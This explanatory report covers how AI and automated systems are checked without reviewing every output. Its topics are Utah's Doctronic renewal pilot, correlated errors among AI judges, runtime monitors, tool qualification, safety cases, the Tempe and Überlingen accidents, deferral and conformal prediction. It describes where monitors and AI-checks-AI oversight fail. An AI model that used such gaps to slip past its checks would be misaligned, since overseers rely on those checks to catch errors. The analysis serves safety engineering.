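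Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If a hospital had told a patient the previous week to stop a medicine and she did not mention it, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and this would count as agreement in the results.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI had disagreed, the company's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

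Doctronic has also cited a 99.2 percent match between its AI's treatment plans and doctors' plans. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, so it is weak evidence on whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

#### The criticism

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had begun. In April the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every decision, so the programme already met the standard of care. This reply answers the objection to phase one but not to phase three. The American College of Physicians objects specifically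 to renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

The strongest criticism concerns missing information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that a dispensing record does not reliably show recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine. It also said that such information matters most in long-term care, which the programme provides. The office still decided not to require access to full medical records. It pointed out that about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

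The comparison with current practice is fair, because patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. But the office's argument partly depends on the claim that the list excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin, a diabetes medicine for which kidney results are relevant, according to the same memo. In the memo, the state also proposed a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, and screening questions and doctor visits for people taking certain blood thinners. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list and deleting a clause in which Doctronic disclaims liability for malpractice. These changes are sensible, but the state proposed them four months after the programme's public launch, and several address concerns that members of its medical and pharmacy boards had raised.

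FDA's role is also in dispute. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think the company is doing something FDA regulates. The decision-support exemption does not seem to apply, because the system deals directly with patients and, after phase one, no professional would review the basis of a renewal before it took effect.

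The system may also change before doctors step back. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers considered many of its referrals too cautious. Those referrals make up about 9 percent of all requests. If the new version approved them all, up to 9 percent of its decisions would be approvals that the phase one results did not cover. Doctors should review those cases before release, as they did for the first 250 patients. New uses should get the same review. Doctronic's other founder suggests in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI could prescribe for strep throat and urinary infections, but a good record on renewals would not show that it can diagnose either.

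### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What it needs to work | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | Separate judgments, a way to settle disagreements, and checks on cases with one reader | The second reader knows the first answer |
| Reviewable recommendations | Time, relevant knowledge, visible reasons and separate tests of overall accuracy | Urgency, or reasons that look sound when the model is poor |
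| Devices that act alone | A narrow task, a trial in realistic conditions, and a later test or a clear advantage over waiting | Patients cannot get follow-up care |
| Staged release | Pass marks set in advance, enough cases of each kind, and fresh review after changes | Reviewers lack the same information as the AI |

In breast screening, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, reveal errors that the radiologist and the AI both made. The Utah programme lacks this advantage, because checking whether doctors agree with Doctronic's system cannot reveal errors they share. Doctronic must report harm it knows about, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that never tells the company. Before doctors stop reviewing each renewal, Utah could follow patients for several months and compare their hospital visits and missed doses with those of similar patients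 who renewed in the usual way.

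## How do engineers verify systems without a person checking every output?

A flight-control computer sends commands too fast for a person to approve each one. Aircraft engineers therefore have other machines check the commands, or they limit the harm a bad one can do. As with the doctors' reviews in Utah, a check can fail for the same reason as the thing it checks.

### Redundant channels

The Airbus A320 has two types of computer that can move its elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Different companies built them around different processors. Each computer also has two channels that run different software:

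1. The pilot moves the sidestick, and both channels read its position.
2. The command channel calculates how far the elevator should move, and moves it.
3. The monitoring channel does the same calculation with its own program.
4. If the two results stay too far apart for too long, the computer switches itself off and another takes over.

Engineers can detect a fault by comparing redundant channels, without knowing which one is wrong, but this works only if the channels disagree, and identical channels may fail in the same way. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with the same software. A number grew too large for the space the programmers had allotted to it, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, shared software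 faults are also the main worry for digital controls in nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs.

Different designs can still share mistakes. Suppose two checkers each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always err together. Then:

Chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

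The first term is the chance that both checkers err by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. If each checker errs 7 percent of the time, both are wrong in 0.49 percent of cases when their errors are independent, but in about 2.4 percent when the correlation is 0.3. Dividing by *p* gives the share of the first checker's mistakes that the second repeats, so the second catches the remaining (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.3 lowers this catch rate from 93 to 65 percent.

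### Using one AI to check another

The correlation between AI systems' errors can be higher than 0.3. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

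Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If 2 percent of the reference answers were wrong, judges with independent errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.2, because good judges would all be marked wrong on those items. That is well below 0.56, so the models probably share many real mistakes.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company. But an earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more shared errors between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge, though disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that correlation.

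Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). But the small models were right only about 66 percent of the time. The table applies these figures to 1,000 yes-or-no answers from a system that gets 70 of them wrong:

| Second checker | Errors it exposes | Errors it repeats | Right answers it disputes |
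|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accurate, independent | 65 | 5 | 65 |
| 93% accurate, correlation 0.3 | 46 | 24 | 46 |
| 93% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 29 | 41 | 29 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 38 | 32 | 308 |

(For checkers with different error rates *p* and *q*, the chance that both are wrong is *pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].)

The weak checker catches more errors than the strong one, whose errors are highly correlated with those of the system it checks. But the weak checker also disagrees with a third of the right answers, and someone has to settle those disagreements. The strong checker is easy to overrate because it rarely disagrees. It and the system it checks agree on about 94 percent of the answers, and 4.4 percent of those shared answers are wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be under 0.6 percent.

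Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. The effective number of independent judges is *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation. In Hossain and colleagues' main group of ten open-weight judges, the average correlation was 0.21, so for estimating an error rate the group was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28 percent of the researchers' comparisons, counting all ten votes as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a test that accounted for the correlation found no significant difference.

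A company that wants one AI to check another should measure the errors they share on cases with known answers. Giving the second check different information will usually help more. For example, running a piece of code and comparing the result with a known answer is a better check than having a second model read the code and assess it.

### Qualifying a tool or verifying its output

Developers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives for reviewing and testing the code. More objectives apply when a failure would do more harm. If a tool writes the code, the developers can verify its output as though a programmer had written it, so they don't have to trust the tool. Or they can skip some of those checks and *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it is reliable enough to replace the checks they skip.

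A companion standard, DO-330, describes qualification. In outline:

1. The developers specify what the tool must do and the conditions in which they will use it.
2. They identify the checks it will replace and the harm that a fault in it could cause. Together these determine one of five qualification levels.
3. The tool's maker supplies evidence for that level, such as detailed requirements and test results.
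4. The developers confirm that the tool works in their own environment, and reassess it when it changes.

For the most critical software, a code generator needs the strictest level of qualification because it can put an error into the aircraft. A testing tool usually needs a lower level because, at worst, it can miss an existing error. Airbus used a qualified code generator from the SCADE family for flight-control software on the A380. The generator turns engineers' diagrams of the control logic into code.

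Qualifying a tool saves time when the tool stays the same and is used on many programs. Suppose qualifying a code generator takes 20,000 hours, and verifying the generated code would take 400 hours per program. Qualification then saves time after the 50th program, provided the tool has not changed by then.

A language model is hard to qualify because nobody can write down the correct output for every request it might receive, and its supplier may replace it within months. An aircraft developer could still use one to draft code and then verify the code in full. Europe's draft Annex 22 would let drug manufacturers make a similar trade-off between testing and human review.

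Verification has to be independent of drafting. If a model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to meet many of the verification objectives.

### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* watches a system while it works and takes control away when the system approaches a limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller that somebody has, a monitor, and a switch. They work in a loop:

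1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the command went ahead.
3. If it could, the switch lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the switch hands control to the backup until the danger has passed.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a ground-collision avoidance system that works this way, except that the main controller is the pilot, who may have fainted during a hard turn. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. When this escape is about to become impossible, the system performs it and then gives control back to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

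The timing of the switch matters a great deal. A car that travels at speed *v*, brakes at rate *a* and takes time *t* to react needs this distance to stop:

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour), with a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 9 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. It covers 10 metres before the brakes engage and 22 while braking, and every extra second of delay adds another 20. A monitor that triggers the brakes when an obstacle is 30 metres away is too late to prevent the collision. If it triggers them at 100 metres, the car will brake for many obstacles that were never in its way.

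An unproven controller can sometimes serve as the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks at each step that the backup has a safe sequence of commands ready. If the next proposed command would leave no safe sequence, the system carries out the last one it stored. In a case study of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on an accurate mathematical model of the aircraft.

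A monitor also depends on what its sensors detect. If the main controller and the monitor both rely on the same neural network to recognise pedestrians, neither will react to someone the network overlooks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

### Proof with a small checker

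Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer may take days to find the two factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the answer. The search program can be huge, badly written or a neural network, because a sound check will reject any wrong answer it produces. A fault in the search can still waste time.

The same idea works for software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Its developers, led by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, proved with the help of a computer that the instructions it produces behave as the original code specifies. They did not prove every part directly. One step has to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots:

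1. An unproven program works out an assignment of values to slots.
2. A small checker compares the code before and after the assignment.
3. If the checker cannot confirm that both versions behave the same way, CompCert stops and produces nothing.

The team had to prove only the checker correct, which was much easier than proving the program that finds the assignment.

In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers on millions of randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs across them. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong output from the proven parts of CompCert. They did find faults outside the proof. One arose because the proof relied on a formal description of a processor that left out a limit on the size of a number.

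A proof can also fail to protect patients if the input data or the specified limit is wrong. Suppose a hospital proves that its dosing program never exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of the recorded weight. If a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program can propose up to 440 milligrams when the limit should be 200, and the proof still holds. It also holds if the correct limit for this medicine is 5 milligrams per kilogram, even though the program can then propose twice the safe dose. Someone who knows the medicine has to review the specification, but one review covers every dose the program will calculate.

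Researchers have also proved facts about small neural networks. In 2017, a Stanford team did this for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system that used 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. This was possible because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and engineers could define the right answer exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not possible, and recommends runtime monitors for the risks that remain.

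### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is where engineers have to explain why their tests, monitors and proofs are enough when taken together. For a hospital's dosing system, part of it might look like this:

- Claim: the system is acceptably safe for proposing doses of one antibiotic to adults with normal kidneys.
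- Argument: dangerous proposals are rare, a separate program blocks those above a limit, and the system refuses patients outside the stated group.
- Evidence: 3,000 test cases without a dangerous proposal, a proof that the limit works, and a trial of the refusals with patients who should have been refused.
- Independent assessment: someone with no stake in the result looks for gaps.

The assessor might ask whether the test and the limit rely on the same patient record. If they do, one wrong entry could make both fail, and the hospital would have to add a check on the record or narrow its claim.

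A safety assessment that nobody takes seriously can be worse than none. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without examining it properly. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

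### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

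The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its developers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then it planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

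The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and oversight. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. She had covered the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators concluded that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

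The car already had a simpler safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it controlled the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent British test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

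After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It also brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention as they drove, and phased out the one-second delay.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells crews how to avoid them. The two units coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives this sequence:

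| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 | | Crew starts to descend as TCAS calls for a climb | TCAS calls for a descent, and the crew follows it |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
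| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was signaling a climb. The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". Nobody in the cockpit mentioned that the other aircraft had probably just received the opposite instruction. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority for avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU therefore listed those rules among the causes, along with the crew's decision to follow the controller.

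The controller was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed airliner on another radio frequency. Technicians' work on the control centre's computers that night had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to get through. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

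The alert and the telephone looked like separate safeguards, but a single maintenance job disabled both.

### Who should have the final say?

In both the Tempe and Überlingen accidents, the final decision fell to someone without the information or time to make it. Concluding from Tempe that people should override machines sooner, or from Überlingen that they should never override them, would miss this shared problem. At Überlingen, TCAS updated its calculations every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and didn't show what TCAS had told either crew. In Tempe, the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before Uber's design left the decision to a person who had received no alert.

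Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Crews are now told to do this. It works only if both crews comply, because a pilot who uses his own judgment instead can make the other aircraft's correct manoeuvre fatal. According to a passage of the report quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS is a "last line of defence", and once it issues an instruction, the only procedure allowed is to follow it.

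That is a reason to trust TCAS, but not automation in general. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A machine should have final authority only if engineers have tested it for that specific decision, it has better information than the person, and one faulty sensor cannot make it choose wrongly. People also need to know in advance whose instructions take priority, because a crew with 36 seconds left does not have time to work it out.

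### Standards for machine learning in late 2026

Existing aviation standards call for engineers to trace each line of code back to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data, so nobody can point to the part that meets a given requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why the existing standards cannot be relied on for such systems.

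The replacement standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), is late. SAE, which writes engineering standards, and its European partner EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *GURU*, from November 2026, still describes the standard as in development. Supporting documents will take longer. A 2025 EUROCAE work list set a target of June 2027 for a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

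Developers can already use guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor the system in use. The agency proposed more detailed specifications in late 2025.

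The car industry is further along, at least in its published standards. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It adds to older standards on equipment faults and on systems that work as designed but still cause danger, as Uber's did when it waited a second before braking. Developers who follow it build an assurance argument, which is much like a safety case. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, but must later confirm, convert or withdraw it.

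These documents specify what evidence developers should collect. Testing still cannot show that a learned system fails no more than once in a billion hours, so the most dangerous functions still need a monitor or a second channel that does not depend on the network.

### Which methods work in drug research?

An aircraft designer can specify exactly how close two aircraft may come, but no chemist can specify a safe molecule that exactly, because safety depends on the dose, the patient and biology that nobody fully understands. Methods that need an exact specification are therefore useful mainly for checking the software and equipment used in drug discovery, rather than the molecules themselves.

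Redundancy carries over well to drug discovery if the second check is physically different from the first. Suppose two toxicity models each miss 7 percent of toxic compounds, and their misses have a correlation of 0.56 because they learned from the same data. Together they miss about 4.1 percent. Replacing one model with a cell test that also misses 7 percent, but with a correlation of only 0.1, lowers this to about 1.1 percent because the cell test tends to miss different compounds.

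The choice between qualifying a tool and checking its output also applies in drug discovery. A laboratory can qualify a program that converts units, because every conversion has a right answer. A model that proposes molecules is better treated like an unqualified code generator, with an experiment to verify each proposal that matters.

Monitors suit equipment and trials. An AI system might adjust the feed to a tank of drug-producing cells, while a simple controller returns to the validated recipe if the temperature or acidity approaches its limit. Many early cancer trials already have a stopping rule that works like a monitor. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of them has a severe reaction. If two patients have severe reactions at the same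 dose, the increases stop. An AI system could propose the doses, and the rule would still apply regardless of the system's predictions.

Unlike a proven controller, this rule often fails. If a dose causes severe reactions in 40 percent of patients, the chance that none of the first three reacts is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent. The chance that exactly one reacts and none of the next three does is another 9.3 percent. In either case the trial would go on to a higher dose, which would happen about 31 percent of the time, so doctors also have to watch each patient.

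Formal proof has the narrowest use. A company could prove that its software never assigns a patient to two treatment groups or exceeds the dose limit in the trial plan. It could even prove that a model's toxicity score for a molecule stays below a threshold, but the molecule might still damage the liver, because the proof covers only the model.

A safety case doesn't need an exact definition of a safe molecule if its claim is narrow. Before human trials, no one has enough evidence to claim that a compound is safe in general, but animal studies, a dose calculation and an emergency plan can support the claim that a single 5-milligram dose is acceptably safe for a healthy adult under observation. An independent assessor can challenge that claim before the first volunteer takes the dose.

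## How can review be designed to catch more errors with less work?

If an AI system is less confident when it is wrong, a company can catch many of its errors by having reviewers check only the fraction of outputs with the lowest confidence scores. This method misses errors the system makes confidently, so the company also has to audit the outputs nobody reviewed and test the reviewers.

### Sending the least certain cases to people

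In *deferral*, a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Usually the system ranks its answers by confidence, and people decide the cases at the bottom. Suppose a system judges 10,000 cases and gets 700 wrong. The least certain 20 percent contain 490 of the errors, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those:

| | Cases | AI errors | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
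| Referred to people | 2,000 | 490 | 392 | 98 |
| Accepted without review | 8,000 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 392 | 308 |

The error rate falls from 7 to 3.1 percent. No one reviewed 210 of the remaining 308 errors, so even perfect reviewers would not have caught them.

This calculation leaves out correct answers that reviewers wrongly change. If that happens to 2 percent of the correct answers they see, deferral leaves 338 errors, while reviewing all 10,000 cases leaves 326 but takes five times the work. Full review is still safer if a missed AI error does more harm than a wrong override.

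Real systems can come close to these figures. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested a model that reads a report of a clinical trial and answers whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. It got 89 of 1,218 answers wrong, or 7.3 percent. The least confident fifth of the answers contained 64 of those errors. The 427 most confident answers contained none, though by the rule of three their true error rate could be as high as 0.7 percent.

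Deferral helps only if whoever receives the hard cases does better on them than the system did. Li also tried sending the fifth of cases where the first model was least confident to a larger AI model. The first model had got about 74 percent of those cases right and the larger one about 69 percent, so overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 91.7 percent. Li reports no margin of error for that drop.

The cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined how well people notice when face recognition software has wrongly matched two faces. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the faces in the remaining ones looked more alike. At the strictest setting, reviewers' detection rate was less than half the rate at lower settings. The rate also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A detection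 rate measured on one system's errors may therefore be wrong for another system's, or for the same system at a different setting.

A high chance of error does not by itself make a case worth reviewing, a distinction reflected in the title of *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026). Suppose 40 percent of one group of answers are wrong, but reviewers have the data to correct only a tenth of those errors. Reviewing 100 answers from that group fixes 4 errors. In another group only 15 percent are wrong, but reviewers can correct four-fifths of the errors, so 100 reviews fix 12. The first group should go to laboratory testing instead, since reviewers lack the data to correct most of its errors.

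### Ranking and calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence should be correct. When Li's model was more than about 93 percent confident, its confidence averaged 98.4 percent and it was right 97.4 percent of the time.

Deferring uncertain answers to human reviewers works only if the system gives wrong answers lower confidence scores than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that reports 93 percent confidence in every answer and is right 93 percent of the time is calibrated, but reviewers can't use its scores to choose which answers to check. Calibration matters when a company sets the cutoff for review by the error rate it can tolerate, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes,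 instead of by the number of cases its staff can review. If the company tolerates fewer errors, it can accept fewer answers without review.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI agents answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, used half the cases to choose a cutoff for each agent and the other half to check that it worked:

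| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases people must review to reach a 76% reliability target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

In 1,000 cases, choosing Sonnet 5 would save 96 reviews. But nobody actually reviewed the referred cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, however hard the case, and calculated:

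Reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90 percent. Even reaching 85 percent would require people to review more than 90 percent of every agent's cases. The comparison at 76 percent is also rough, because both agents exceeded that target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8 and 85.6 percent. One reason is that some agents use only a few confidence values, which limits the possible cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the researchers found no workable cutoff for it other than reviewing every case.

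Chatrath and colleagues also show why a company should choose a cutoff with a margin. When they tuned cutoffs to just meet a target on the first half of the cases, only 46 percent of the cutoffs passed a statistical test on the second half. Aiming five points above the target raised this to 95 percent.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* uses cases with known answers to say how far a model's predictions can be trusted. Suppose a model predicts how readily compounds dissolve in fat, and chemists have measured 99 compounds that the model did not learn from:

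1. For each compound, they calculate the gap between the prediction and the measurement.
2. They sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is, say, 1.2 units.
3. They report every new prediction as a range, from 1.2 units below it to 1.2 units above.

Such a range has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. If the new compound comes from the same pool as the 99, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. With *n* measured compounds and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, the chemists take the gap in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the ranges will then be too wide to be useful.

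The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the measured compounds and the new one could swap places without changing the statistics. It fails if chemists calibrate on familiar compounds and then move to a new chemical series.

For a yes-or-no question, the method can answer "toxic", "safe" or both, and a company can refer every compound that gets both answers to a human reviewer. A 90 percent guarantee applies to all compounds, including those that get both answers. Those compounds can't count as errors because one of the two answers must be right, so the error rate among single answers is higher than 10 percent. If 20 percent of compounds get both answers, the errors, which make up 10 percent of all compounds, fall among the other 80 percent, and one in eight single answers is wrong.

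The guarantee is also an average over all compounds, so the sets can contain the right answer less often for rare kinds. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested a model that predicts whether compounds enter the brain. With a target of 90 percent, the sets contained the right answer for 93 percent of compounds overall, but for only 79 percent of those that stay out, which are less common. Calibrating each kind separately largely fixes this. In another of their tests, it raised the figure for the less common kind from 87 to 94 percent. In a toxicity screen, toxic compounds are usually the less common kind, so the company should calibrate them separately.

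### Confident errors and unfamiliar compounds

Srivastava and Kassetty also measured what happens when exchangeability fails, by testing a model of fat solubility on compounds with core structures it had not seen. Its 90 percent ranges contained the true value only 84.1 percent of the time when they were calibrated on compounds with familiar structures. Calibrating on compounds with new structures raised this to 90.4 percent, but it required laboratory results for 428 such compounds and made the ranges about 15 percent wider. The brain-entry model stayed above its target with either calibration, so ranges can still meet their target when exchangeability fails, although this is no longer guaranteed.

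The solubility model's uncertainty was also a poor guide to which compounds were unfamiliar. It was high mainly where similar compounds in the training data had widely scattered values. The most uncertain tenth of compounds included only 1.25 times as many highly unfamiliar ones as a random tenth would, even though the model's errors were linked more closely to unfamiliarity than to scatter. Conformal prediction could not correct this, because it widened every prediction range by the same amount and left the ranking unchanged. The study covers one type of model and no toxicity data, but it supports a separate review rule for unfamiliar compounds, however confident the model is.

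Uncertainty is also a bad reason to discard a compound. When the researchers discarded the fifth of compounds with the most uncertain predictions before picking the 124 most promising, the share of picks that were actually good fell from 61.5 to 59.1 percent.

Researchers can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) does this when the mix of outcomes changes, and *KMM-CP* (2026) tests corrections for changes in the compounds themselves, using toxicity and other data. Neither approach can help with a family of compounds that has no examples in the calibration data.

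It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will harm a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by less than 1 percent on some tasks and by more than 70 percent on others. In the worst cases, the models became more confident as they made more errors, so deferral would have sent fewer of those cases to people. Standard tests for changed data detected a change on all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which ones had become unreliable, which can only be determined by checking predictions against the correct answers.

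### Designing the review itself

A reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer can't be swayed by it. Deferral makes this practical, because she has to judge only the referred cases from scratch. The doctors diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus judged first and still let most of the AI's errors through. But a recorded first answer shows whether the reviewer was wrong from the start or changed her mind after seeing the AI's answer, and these problems need different remedies.

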